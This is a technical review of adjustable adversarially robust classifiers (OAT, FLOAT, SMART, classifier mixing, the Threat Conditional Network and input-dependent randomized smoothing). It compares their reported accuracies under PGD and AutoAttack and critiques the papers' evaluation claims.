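A conditioned model is more useful if it also works at values of λ it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues tested λ at 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and report accuracies similar to or better than those of networks trained specifically for each value. This is good evidence that the model works in the wide gap between 0.4 and 1, where training included no values. But the test didn't cover values between 0 and 0.1, where the jump occurs. Drawing λ from the whole interval during training changed accuracy on SVHN by at most 0.2 points and took 10% more passes through the data.

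The most accurate setting leads on clean images and the most robust one leads at 8/255, so their robustness curves cross somewhere in between, but Wang and colleagues did not measure where. A defender who expects attacks at an intermediate budget, such as 2/255, can't tell from these results which λ to use.

The attacks were also fairly weak. The main results use seven-step PGD, the same attack as in training. Further tests on SVHN use 20-step PGD, the single-step method and a ten-step variant with momentum, all at 8/255. None of the tests used AutoAttack, although Croce and Hein had published it that year. The figures near λ = 0 are the most doubtful, because ordinary training produces highly confident networks, and PGD can fail on these. A stronger attack might make the 37.32% much lower.

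### Adding model size as a setting

Wang and colleagues also built a version called OATS, which has a second setting, for the network's width. At a width of 0.5, the model uses only the first half of the channels in each layer, so it needs less computing power. Each width needs its own pair of normalizations, so three widths require six versions of every normalization layer. Training on each batch involves attacking and updating the network at all three widths.

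The baseline was a network with adjustable width but a fixed λ. At a width of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, the most robust OATS setting beat the most robust baseline by 0.67 points on clean images and 1.34 points under attack. Wang and colleagues left out a width of 0.25 because its robust accuracy was too low to be useful. Varying width as well as λ also multiplies the number of classifiers to test, and six values of λ with three widths give 18.

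### Objections from the referees

The sharpest objection in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) concerns the shape of the trade-off. Robust accuracy barely changes over part of the range of λ and then drops suddenly, which led one referee to conclude that OAT had simply put different subnetworks together. That is a fair description of the step at λ = 0, because OAT uses two normalizations, but it fits the non-zero settings less well, since they share every weight and differ only through FiLM.

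The same referee considered it too weak a test to use the same PGD attack as in training, and suggested testing with 40 steps after training with ten. The published paper tests with up to 20. The referee also asked for the test on unseen settings to use CIFAR-10 instead of SVHN, because other results are easier to compare there, but the published test still uses SVHN. Another referee doubted that a handful of λ values could represent the whole range. The paper addresses this reasonably well, at least on SVHN, with results from a denser set of values and from continuous sampling.

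The paper doesn't adequately explain how a user should choose λ. When a referee asked, Wang and colleagues replied that larger values favour robustness and suggested that a self-driving car might use a more cautious setting in adverse surroundings. The car would still need some way to recognize such surroundings, and an attacker may give no sign of being there.

The referees nevertheless agreed to accept the paper. The critical referee raised their score after the authors' reply but still found the mathematical formulation imprecise, and the decision published by NeurIPS includes a request to correct it. Part of the referee's complaint was that standard adversarial training uses λ = 1, so the baselines at other values are a different method.

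### FLOAT and SMART

In *FLOAT*, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues criticized OAT because FiLM's small networks add many parameters and because the results depend heavily on which λ values are used in training. On CIFAR-10, they found that changing this set of values moved OAT's clean accuracy by up to 11.03 points and its robust accuracy by up to 21.97 points. Some sets left no robustness at λ = 0. Wang and colleagues had found almost no difference between two sets, but those sets differed only by the values 0.6 and 0.8, and the test was on SVHN.

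FLOAT drops FiLM and adds random noise to the weights instead:

$$\hat\theta^{\,l}=\theta^{\,l}+\lambda\,\alpha^{l}\,\eta^{\,l}.$$

Here θˡ is the weights in layer l, ηˡ is noise with the same standard deviation as those weights, and αˡ is a learned scale. Training uses only two values of λ. Half of each batch is clean images at λ = 0, without noise, and the other half is attacked images at λ = 1. FLOAT keeps the two normalizations. After training, the user can scale the noise to any level between none and full.

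Kundu and colleagues saw robustness drop sharply in both OAT and FLOAT where the normalization switches, so they also tried switching at 0.5 instead of 0. At a setting of 0.2, this raised clean accuracy by 4.76 points and lowered robust accuracy by 15.9 points, averaged over five image datasets. The change makes the transition more gradual but doesn't remove the jump, because by their formula the noise rises to full strength at 0.5 and falls to almost nothing just above it, where the normalization also changes.

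They also report that OAT took up to 1.43 times as long as FLOAT for each pass through the data. Plain adversarial training, which has no FiLM layers, took up to 1.37 times as long as FLOAT, so most of FLOAT's saving probably comes from attacking only half of each batch.

*Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) went further towards separate networks. Its method, SMART, shares all the weights in the early layers. In the later layers, the clean path and the adversarial path each use a fixed half of the weights, and a quarter of the weights belong to both. Without this overlap, the adversarial path's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.04% to 84.60%, and its robust accuracy fell from 57.84% to 51.56%. So the two tasks can help each other in some layers, even though their statistics conflict.

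Kundu and colleagues compare the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, at a budget of 8/255:

| Setting | Measure | Separate networks | OAT | FLOAT | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | Clean accuracy | 94.81% | 92.82% | 95.22% | 95.26% |
| λ = 0 | Accuracy under attack | 0.84% | 21.72% | 21.97% | 19.36% |
| λ = 1 | Clean accuracy | 87.43% | 88.15% | 89.01% | 89.04% |
| λ = 1 | Accuracy under attack | 55.72% | 53.67% | 56.31% | 57.84% |
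| Both | Parameters, relative to one network | at least 2 | 1.47 | 1 | 0.54 |

In this comparison, OAT falls about two points short of the separate networks in clean accuracy at λ = 0 and in accuracy under attack at λ = 1. FLOAT and SMART match or beat the separate networks on both. But for the FLOAT experiments, Kundu and colleagues trained OAT on the λ values 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, which is not the set that Wang and colleagues used. If the OAT figures in the table come from the same training, they may understate the method's performance, since Kundu and colleagues found OAT very sensitive to the choice of training values.

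There is little evidence on how any of the three methods performs against stronger attacks. The FLOAT experiments include a version of AutoAttack for randomized defences, but they compare only FLOAT and plain adversarial training, and FLOAT did better. The SMART experiments add only the single-step attack. None of the three papers reports OAT's accuracy under AutoAttack, which is worth measuring because researchers still cite OAT, for instance in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

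FLOAT is also the only one of the three tested at several budgets. At λ = 1, its accuracy under PGD fell towards zero as the budget grew. Kundu and colleagues ran this test to check that the attack worked properly, since a defence that survives unlimited changes must be misleading the attack. They mention a similar trend at other values of λ, but they don't use the curves to find the best value for each budget.

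### Mixing a clean and a robust classifier

A defender can get a similar adjustment without training a conditioned network at all. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run an ordinary classifier and a robust one side by side and average their class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x).$$

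The share α is the setting. The probabilities change smoothly with α, without the jump that OAT has at zero. However, the defender has to store and run two networks.

Mixing also allows a proof. Suppose the robust classifier's probability for the correct class exceeds that of every other class by at least μ, everywhere in the ball. At worst, the ordinary classifier puts all its probability on one wrong class, which lowers the mixture's lead by 1 − α. The robust classifier contributes at least αμ. The prediction therefore stays correct if αμ is greater than 1 − α, or equivalently if

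$$\alpha>\frac{1}{1+\mu}.$$

With μ = 0.25, one proof about the robust classifier certifies the mixture at every setting above 0.8. With μ = 1, the largest possible lead, it certifies every setting above 0.5. Below 0.5, no such guarantee is possible without knowing something about how the ordinary classifier behaves under attack. A proof about OAT at one λ does not extend to other values of λ in this way, because nothing limits how much FiLM changes the classifier between settings.

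The guarantee depends on averaging the outputs. Weight interpolation averages the two networks' weights, so only one network has to be run, but proofs about the original two don't carry over to it. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every input. Swapping the two neurons gives a second network that computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights position by position makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

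Bai and colleagues then let α vary with the input. Another network, adapted from a detector of adversarial images, estimates whether the image has been attacked and sets α accordingly. They prove that an ideal choice of α exists, under which the mixture is right whenever either classifier is. The proof is of limited practical help because it relies on the true label to choose α, and that label is unknown when the model is in use.

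Learning α also gives the attacker another target, because lowering α shifts the mixture toward the ordinary classifier, which has little resistance. Bai and colleagues therefore added lowering α to AutoAttack's goals and trained the detector against the modified attack. On CIFAR-100, the system had 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It ranked second for robustness on RobustBench at the time, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any other listed model. They claim robustness for the detector only against the kinds of attack used in its training, and they cite earlier work in which attackers bypassed a similar detector by targeting it and the classifier together.

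## The Threat Conditional Network: one model conditioned on the budget

The Threat Conditional Network, or TCN, takes the perturbation budget as its extra input, whereas OAT takes a loss weight and keeps the budget at 8/255. A user who expects changes of up to 4/255 sets TCN to 4/255. Hou and Liu introduced TCN in September 2026, in the same preprint as their five specialists. They claim in the abstract that a single TCN matches or surpasses the whole set of specialists and adapts across "an infinite continuum of threat levels".

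TCN shares nearly all its weights across budgets and lets a small added part depend on ε. This design assumes that different budgets pull a network's weights in different directions. Xue, Wang and colleagues provide independent support for this in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*. They studied the gradients of the clean loss and the adversarial loss, which give the direction in which each loss rises fastest. Where the gradients conflict, a training step that lowers one loss can raise the other. They found, in theory and in experiments, that this conflict grows with the attack budget. They blame it for the poor trade-off that results from averaging the two losses, as OAT does.

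### How ε enters the network

The common part, or backbone, is an ordinary image classifier, either ResNet-18 or WideResNet-28-10. TCN adjusts the channels in its layers with the same kind of scaling and shifting as OAT's FiLM:

$$\mathcal T_\varepsilon\circ F(x)=(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\varepsilon).$$

Here F(x) is a layer's stack of channels, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own number. If Γ and B are zero, the layer's output is unchanged, so Γ and B only need to encode how each budget differs from the behaviour shared across budgets.

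The plain number ε is an awkward input, because all five training budgets lie between 0 and 0.031. Hou and Liu therefore convert it into random Fourier features, which are the heights of several waves at the point ε. The usual form is

$$\phi(\varepsilon)=\big(\cos 2\pi\omega_1\varepsilon,\ \sin 2\pi\omega_1\varepsilon,\ \dots,\ \cos 2\pi\omega_k\varepsilon,\ \sin 2\pi\omega_k\varepsilon\big),$$

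with frequencies ω drawn at random. Each cosine and sine pair is a point on a circle. With ω = 255/8, the budgets 0, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 land at 0°, 45°, 90° and 180°, which are easy to tell apart. However, 8/255 makes a full turn and lands back at 0°. At half that frequency it lands at 180°, so the two frequencies together separate all five budgets.

Unlike OAT's vectors, Fourier features can show which settings are close together. If the frequencies are low enough, nearby budgets map to nearby points on every circle.

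Hou and Liu list a value of Γ for each of 16 layers. Γ falls in every layer as the setting rises, and it falls most in the second, where the scale 1 + Γ drops from 1.025 at setting 0 to 0.989 at 8/255. They suggest that TCN shrinks unstable responses when it is set for stronger attacks. However, they also write that the magnitude of Γ tends to increase with ε, which contradicts their table. The shrinkage may be part of the explanation, but a change of under 4% is small, and a single figure for a layer can hide much larger changes in individual channels.

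On ResNet-18, the additions increase the parameter count by 4.6%, from 11.17 to 11.69 million, and the computation for each image by less than 0.1%.

### Training on five budgets

TCN's training follows the usual minimum over a maximum, with an additional average over budgets:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{\varepsilon\sim P}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(\mathcal T_\varepsilon\circ F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

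The same ε limits the attack and serves as the network's setting, so in training the setting always matches the attack budget. The distribution P assigns ε = 0 a probability of M/(M + 4) and divides the rest equally among 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. With M = 3, three draws in seven are clean, and each nonzero budget gets one draw in seven.

Favouring clean images helped on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, increasing M from 1 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 93.85% and the mean over the five budgets from 73.82% to 74.66%. At M = 4 the mean fell to 74.30%. The main CIFAR-10 results use M = 3 for ResNet-18 and M = 2 for WideResNet-28-10. If Hou and Liu chose these values from test results, the choice slightly favours TCN.

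Training one TCN should also take much less compute than training the five specialists. At the rate used earlier for training steps with an attack, and if clean draws skip the attack, a TCN run with M = 3 takes as much compute as about 5.6 ordinary runs. The five specialists take as much as 37.

### Matched settings under PGD

Hou and Liu's best evidence comes from CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, under 20-step PGD. When its budget setting matches the attack strength, TCN scores 93.85% on clean images and 87.46%, 80.49%, 66.36% and 45.16% at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. It beats the matched specialist by 0.66 to 2.06 points at every attacked budget, but trails the ordinary network by 1.24 points on clean images. Its mean accuracy is 74.66%, slightly above the specialists' 73.96%.

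TCN also beats the network trained on varied budgets without the extra input, which averages 71.23%. Part of this lead comes from the additional clean images. With M = 1, the five budgets are equally common and TCN leads by 2.6 points. If the varied-budget network drew from the same five budgets, the extra input adds roughly that much when the defender knows the attack strength.

TCN's leads over the specialists are small. With 10,000 test images, the difference between two independent accuracies in this range has a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.7 points, and only the lead at 8/255 is close to three standard errors. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but training runs also vary, and Hou and Liu report no spread over repeated runs. The safer conclusion is that TCN matches rather than beats the specialists in this test. Matching them would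 still be a good result for one network of nearly the same size as each specialist.

### What knowing the attack strength is worth

Matched settings presume that the defender knows how strong the attack is. Hou and Liu also tested each setting against all five strengths. These are their results for three of the settings, again for CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and PGD, in per cent:

| Setting | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Mean |
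|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 | 62.31 |
| 1/255 | 92.86 | 87.46 | 79.48 | 58.06 | 22.16 | 68.00 |
| 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |
| Matched | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |

A wrong setting can greatly reduce accuracy. If a defender expects no attack and uses setting 0, TCN's accuracy at 8/255 is only 11.68%, though the ordinary network's is 0.00%. At 1/255 the gap is larger, with 86.60% for TCN and 57.86% for the ordinary network. TCN's training used setting 0 only on clean images, so resistance learned at the other settings evidently carries over through the shared weights.

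If a defender always uses the 8/255 setting, TCN's mean accuracy is 73.14%, only 1.52 points below the matched mean. With the setting fixed, TCN is in effect an ordinary network with fixed scales and shifts, yet it beats the 8/255 specialist at every budget, by 2.1 to 4.1 points. It also does about as well as the varied-budget network on clean images and 5.95 points better at 8/255. Much of TCN's advantage over the other networks under PGD therefore doesn't depend on changing the setting.

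At 4/255, the 8/255 setting beats the matched one, 69.80% to 66.36%. The gap is 344 images, far too many to be due to chance in the choice of test images. The specialists show the same reversal, but by only 20 images. If a defender who knew the attack strength used the 8/255 setting for the two largest strengths, the mean would rise to 75.35%. On this evidence, knowing the exact strength adds about 2.2 points on average.

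The most valuable thing to know is whether an attack is taking place at all, which the average does not show. Compared with a fixed setting of 8/255, matching the setting to the budget gains 6.41 points on clean images and 3.73 at 1/255, but only 0.91 at 2/255. The average also counts clean images as one fifth of all inputs, which will rarely be realistic.

Suppose instead that a share q of inputs comes from an attacker working at 8/255 and the rest are clean. At setting 0, the model is correct on 93.85(1 − q) + 11.68q per cent of inputs, and the same formula applies to the other settings with their own accuracies. Among the three settings in the table, 0 is best for q below about 9%, 1/255 is best from there to about 19%, and 8/255 is best above that. A defender who expects few attacks could sensibly choose a low setting, provided that a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary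 mistake. If a single successful attack would be disastrous, only the worst case matters, which favours 8/255.

Hou and Liu acknowledge that TCN needs the threat level as an input. They leave the case where this level is unknown to future work and suggest using Bayesian inference or a detector of adversarial images, either of which would act as a selector.

The TCN paper attributes the model's tolerance of wrong settings to its shared internal representation. As evidence, it reports how far each model's internal values on clean images moved from those of the model for ε = 0. In one early layer, the distance was 698 for the 1/255 specialist and 70 for TCN's 1/255 setting. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because independently trained networks need not put the same pattern in the same channel. Even two networks that compute identical functions can appear far apart if their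 channels are in a different order.

Comparing the final class scores is fairer because their order is the same in every network. The distance was 52.5 for the specialist and 17.6 for TCN at 1/255, and 98.8 for the specialist and 86.3 for TCN at 8/255. So TCN's outputs change more gradually at first, but by 8/255 they have moved almost as far as the specialist's.

### AutoAttack reverses the ranking

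The figures so far all come from 20-step PGD. In their appendix, Hou and Liu repeat the tests with AutoAttack and write that TCN "consistently matches or surpasses" the best specialist at every budget, under every attack and with both backbones. Their own numbers contradict this. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with each specialist at its own budget and TCN at the matched setting:

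| Backbone | Budget | TCN, PGD | Specialist, PGD | TCN, AutoAttack | Specialist, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1/255 | 87.46 | 86.80 | 84.25 | 83.65 |
| ResNet-18 | 2/255 | 80.49 | 79.28 | 73.92 | 75.03 |
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 66.36 | 65.51 | 54.66 | 56.07 |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 45.16 | 43.10 | 25.28 | 31.29 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1/255 | 88.49 | 88.55 | 86.36 | 85.66 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 82.32 | 81.91 | 76.03 | 77.53 |
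| WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 68.87 | 68.66 | 52.76 | 63.09 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 46.63 | 45.09 | 24.47 | 37.51 |

Under AutoAttack, TCN beats the specialists only at 1/255. On ResNet-18 it is 6 points behind at 8/255, more than nine standard errors, and on WideResNet-28-10 it is 10 points behind at 4/255 and 13 behind at 8/255. Even the 4/255 specialist does better than TCN at 8/255, with 26.78% on ResNet-18 and 31.49% on WideResNet-28-10. Averaged over the five budgets, including clean accuracy, TCN reaches 66.4% on ResNet-18 and the specialists 68.2%. On WideResNet-28-10, TCN averages 66.8% and the specialists 71.8%.

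The abstract claims that TCN matches or surpasses the specialists. On CIFAR-10, this holds at every attacked budget only for ResNet-18 under PGD and the single-step attack, and even there it fails on clean images. With WideResNet-28-10, the claim roughly holds under PGD, but under the single-step attack TCN trails the matched specialists by 0.4 to 2.1 points at 1, 2 and 4/255. The losses under AutoAttack matter more because the 8/255 specialist is itself a weak baseline. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from 2022 with 52.48% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than twice TCN's 25.28%, and 85.71% clean accuracy, only 1.7 points below TCN's at the same setting.

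### What the fall from PGD to AutoAttack can show

At 8/255 on ResNet-18, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered TCN's accuracy by 19.9 points and the specialist's by 11.8. On WideResNet-28-10, the drops were 22.2 and 7.6 points. TCN's drops show that PGD missed adversarial examples for about a fifth of the test images. TCN's robust accuracy at that budget and setting is therefore at most 25.28% on ResNet-18 and 24.47% on WideResNet-28-10.

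These results don't strictly prove that the specialist is more robust, because its accuracies of 31.29% and 37.51% are also upper bounds. A stronger attack might lower the specialist's accuracy more than TCN's. But there is no particular reason to expect that, and running the same standard attack on both networks gives better evidence than PGD.

The cause of the larger fall is also unclear. One possible cause is gradient masking, in which a defence appears strong because its gradients are hidden, although it is still vulnerable, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) explains. The scales in TCN could conceivably have this effect at high settings, but nobody has shown that they do. Another possibility is that 20 steps of fixed size were too few. AutoAttack differs from this PGD in several respects, including a momentum term in its updates, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*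 (2026) points out.

Hou and Liu report only AutoAttack's combined result, but results for each component would help to tell these explanations apart. If AutoAttack's improved PGD reduced TCN's accuracy to about 25% with the ordinary loss, the original attack was too short or badly tuned. If most of the drop came from AutoAttack's other loss or from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the problem was the gradients that PGD followed.

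TCN passes the two simple checks that the published numbers allow. At 8/255, its accuracy is 54.74% under the single-step attack and lower under the repeated attack, which should be the stronger of the two. Its accuracy also falls at each setting as the attack strength rises. Both checks are easy to pass, and the specialists pass them too.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of quantum attention models, has a stricter list of checks. PGD with a very large budget must fool the model. PGD must also reach a higher loss than a random change, and an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone must not do better than PGD. The loss must never fall as the budget grows. If any of these checks fails, the audit allows no robustness claim for that model.

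The check with a very large budget resembles the one that Kundu and colleagues ran on FLOAT. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a momentum version of PGD with the usual loss left one ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255. Accuracy should be zero at that budget, so the result showed that the attack was broken. Another common check, used in *MemLoss* (2025), is to increase the number of steps and random restarts and see whether accuracy drops further. This would reveal an attack that had stopped too early, but it is less reliable against masking, since an attack that gets a gradient of zero at one step will get it again at the next.

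The same doubt applies to the table of settings, because Hou and Liu report AutoAttack results for TCN only at matched settings. It is therefore unknown whether the 8/255 setting still beats the 4/255 setting against attacks of 4/255. Its lead there was 3.4 points under PGD, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 11.7 points for the 4/255 setting and 19.9 points for the 8/255 setting, each at its own budget. The estimated benefit of knowing the attack strength, 2.2 points, could therefore change considerably.

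### Other datasets

Outside CIFAR-10, TCN often loses to the specialists under PGD as well. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The next table gives TCN's accuracy minus the matched specialist's, in percentage points, for all three datasets:

| Dataset and backbone | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.24 | +0.66 | +1.21 | +0.85 | +2.06 |
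| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | −0.81 | −0.06 | +0.41 | +0.21 | +1.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −4.71 | −2.03 | −1.78 | +4.56 | +0.24 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | −2.96 | +1.39 | +0.39 | −1.65 | −0.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | −5.41 | −2.74 | −1.07 | −0.24 | −2.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | −1.36 | +0.98 | −0.38 | −5.56 | −17.79 |

TCN beats the specialists in 12 of the 30 comparisons, none of them on clean images. It trails by the most on Tiny-ImageNet at 8/255, where TCN with the larger backbone scores 21.82% and the specialist scores 39.61%. A defender would do better on this dataset with a single specialist. With ResNet-18, the specialist trained for 4/255 beats TCN at every budget except 8/255, even though only TCN receives the attack strength. With WideResNet-28-10, the 4/255 specialist's mean is 51.9% and TCN's is 49.4%.

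TCN's largest lead in the table is 4.56 points, at 4/255 on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, where its accuracy is 38.86%. But when Hou and Liu varied M from 1 to 4 for the same backbone and dataset, none of the four networks exceeded 34.48% at that budget, and none reached the 70.71% clean accuracy in the main results. The other main results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each match one of the networks in that comparison exactly, so this one probably comes from a different training setup or contains an error. With any of those four networks, the lead at 4/255 would be at most 0.18 points.

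Hou and Liu also applied the method to text. They trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to sort news articles from the AG News dataset, and attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones until the label changes. The budget here is a threshold for how different a replacement word may be:

| Threshold | Matched specialist | Specialist for 0.9 | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
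| 0.0 | 94.2% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% | 83.9% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 45.9% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 33.9% | 31.5% |
| 0.7 | 17.5% | 23.5% | 20.4% |
| 0.9 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 19.8% |

TCN beats the matched specialists at the four middle thresholds, but the single specialist for 0.9 beats TCN at the three largest thresholds and has a slightly higher mean, 51.3% against 50.8%. The specialists' clean accuracies all lie between 93.1% and 94.5%, so training against strong attacks lowers clean accuracy only a little here. Because the budgets conflict so little on this task, it is a poor test of a design meant to resolve that conflict.

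### Settings between the trained ones

The claim of a continuum depends on how TCN behaves at budgets outside its training set. Hou and Liu tested attacks of 3, 5, 6 and 7/255, which they call unseen budgets. However, they always rounded TCN's setting up to the next trained value, so the network never received an untrained value as input. They set it to 4/255 against the 3/255 attack and to 8/255 against the other three.

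With the setting at 8/255, TCN scored 64.04%, 57.63% and 51.35% at budgets of 5, 6 and 7/255, compared with 60.05%, 54.47% and 48.70% for the 8/255 specialist. TCN's scores lie within half a point of a straight line between its results at 4/255 and 8/255 with the same setting. This is unsurprising, because all five results come from one fixed classifier, whose robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The test adds points to that classifier's robustness curve, as a similar test would for any specialist.

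Rounding up is a sensible way to use TCN, and the test suits that use. But a network used this way has only five settings, so the test doesn't support a claim about a continuum of settings. Wang and colleagues did test OAT at loss weights not used in training, and it performed well.

Even with a smooth encoding of ε, whether an untrained setting resembles its neighbours depends on the frequencies and on how Γ and B have learned to use them. At the low frequency in the earlier example, 3/255 lands at 135° on the circle, between the trained settings 2/255 and 4/255. At a frequency of ω = 255, every whole-number budget lands at 0°, and 4.5/255 lands on the opposite side, where there were no training examples.

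Hou and Liu compared the Fourier features with two alternatives, using seven budgets from 0 to 0.3, on a different scale from the main results. One alternative learns a separate vector for each budget, and the other uses the plain number. The plain number hardly helped, giving 62.7% at a budget of 0.1 and 28.1% at 0.2, while a network trained on varied budgets without any extra input reached 63.2% and 31.8%. Hou and Liu report the best overall results with Fourier features, so the choice of encoding matters.

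The TCN paper attributes the weakness of separate vectors to the lack of smooth interpolation between budgets, but the comparison doesn't really isolate this cause. Separate vectors exist only for trained budgets, so the test can include them only if its budgets were used in training or are rounded to values that were. A direct test would set the trained TCN to 3/255, 5/255 and 6/255 and compare its performance with that of the same network at the trained settings on either side.

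### Replication

The work is still a preprint, and there is no sign yet of a peer-reviewed version, public code or an independent replication. A fair replication would need better specialists, trained with early stopping to limit robust overfitting, as in *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). Each of the five specialists can stop training at a different point, but TCN's settings share weights, so they must all stop at the same point, even if robust accuracy at 8/255 peaks long before clean accuracy does.

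## Dual randomized smoothing: choosing the setting from the input and certifying the choice

TCN needs the attack strength as an input, and a defender seldom knows it. A selector, which chooses the setting from the image, would remove this need. But the selector receives the image only after the attacker has altered it, so the attacker can target the selector as well as the classifier. If an 8/255 attack made the selector choose setting 0, TCN would lose most of the accuracy that the 8/255 setting keeps under PGD.

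### Detectors and adaptive defences

The most direct way to choose the setting is to detect attacks, but detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten in 2017, and Bai and colleagues had to train their detector on attacks designed to evade it.

Tramèr (2022) showed that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying attacked images correctly. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. We can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given an image x′ within ε/2 of x, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x′ for an image that the original accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because x is in range, and the label is correct because every image in range lies within ε of x. The search would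 take far too long in practice, but the argument suggests that detection offers no easy way around robust classification.

Other defences adapt to each input. Some use optimization to clean up the image before classifying it, and others adjust the network's weights or internal values. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine such defences on CIFAR-10, eight of them at 8/255, using full knowledge of how each one worked. The robust accuracy originally reported was too high for all nine. Four made an already robust network weaker, in one case lowering its robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8%. The highest accuracy among the nine was 66.6%, the same as that network's accuracy without the defence. The largest improvement was from 0.0% to 33.7%, for a defence originally reported to reach 69.71%, and that defence made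 classification 176 times slower.

In one such error, a defence appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%, partly in a test on images that AutoAttack had produced against the undefended network. AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial one, so most of the test images were clean. When Croce and colleagues instead used images made to maximise the undefended network's loss, the defence scored 52.2%, below the undefended network's 53.9%.

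### A radius that can be wrong

Randomized smoothing also needs a selector, because the best setting of its noise level σ differs from image to image. An image far from any decision boundary can still be classified correctly under heavy noise, which can give it a large certified radius, while an image near a boundary needs a small σ to be classified correctly.

Several early methods searched for the σ that gave each test image the largest certified radius and reported the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, objected that these certificates are invalid. The smoothing theorem assumes that the classifier uses the same σ at every point. If the attacker's change to the image also changes σ, the defender uses a different smoothed classifier, which the proof doesn't cover.

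A made-up example with a single number as input shows how wrong the radius can be. The base classifier outputs B between 0.9 and 1.1 and A everywhere else, and the selector sets σ = 1 at x = 0 and σ = 0.05 at x = 1. At x = 0, about 95.2% of the noisy copies get the label A, so the formula gives a radius of 1.66. But at x = 1, well inside that radius, about 95% of the noisy copies land between 0.9 and 1.1, so the smoothed label is B.

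### Earlier remedies

One remedy is to store past choices of σ. A 2021 method by Lei Wang and colleagues divides the input space into regions, gives each region one σ, and keeps every certified ball inside a single region. It creates and stores these regions as test images arrive. Súkeník and colleagues point out that the classifier then depends on the order of its inputs, which an attacker could manipulate. A camera that used this method to control entry to a building could never restart safely, because a restart would erase the regions that its earlier certificates depend on. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports that two methods use such a memory and that their developers found quite limited benefits from varying σ.

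Súkeník and colleagues instead let σ vary slowly, with a limit r on its relative rate of change:

$$|\log\sigma(x_0)-\log\sigma(x_1)|\le r\,\|x_0-x_1\|_2 .$$

They computed valid radii under this condition but also proved that r must be tiny for images. On CIFAR-10, if 99.9% of the noisy copies at x₀ agree, no certificate can cover a point where σ is less than 0.953 times its value at x₀. On ImageNet the limit is 0.994.

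The reason is the length of the noise. With 3,072 numbers and σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35 between copies. Lowering σ by 5% shortens it by 1.4, or about four standard deviations. A base classifier could in principle detect the noise level from this length alone and change its answer, even if the image stayed the same. The share p measured at one σ can't rule out such a classifier. *SmoothMix* (2021) contains a similar theorem and concludes that σ must be almost constant within the region to be certified.

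Their own σ depends on how far an image is from its 20 nearest training images, and changes by at most about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10, this did better than a fixed σ at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the sudden drop at the sampling ceiling, but was generally worse at 0.5. Clean accuracy did not change significantly, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also found no notable improvement over a fixed σ.

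The 2023 multi-scale method is a cascade of smoothed classifiers that starts with the largest σ and moves to a smaller one only if the classifier abstains. This needs no memory, but the largest σ that gives an answer is often not the best one. An image might have a radius of 0.1 at σ = 1.0 and 0.6 at σ = 0.25, but the cascade would stop at 1.0.

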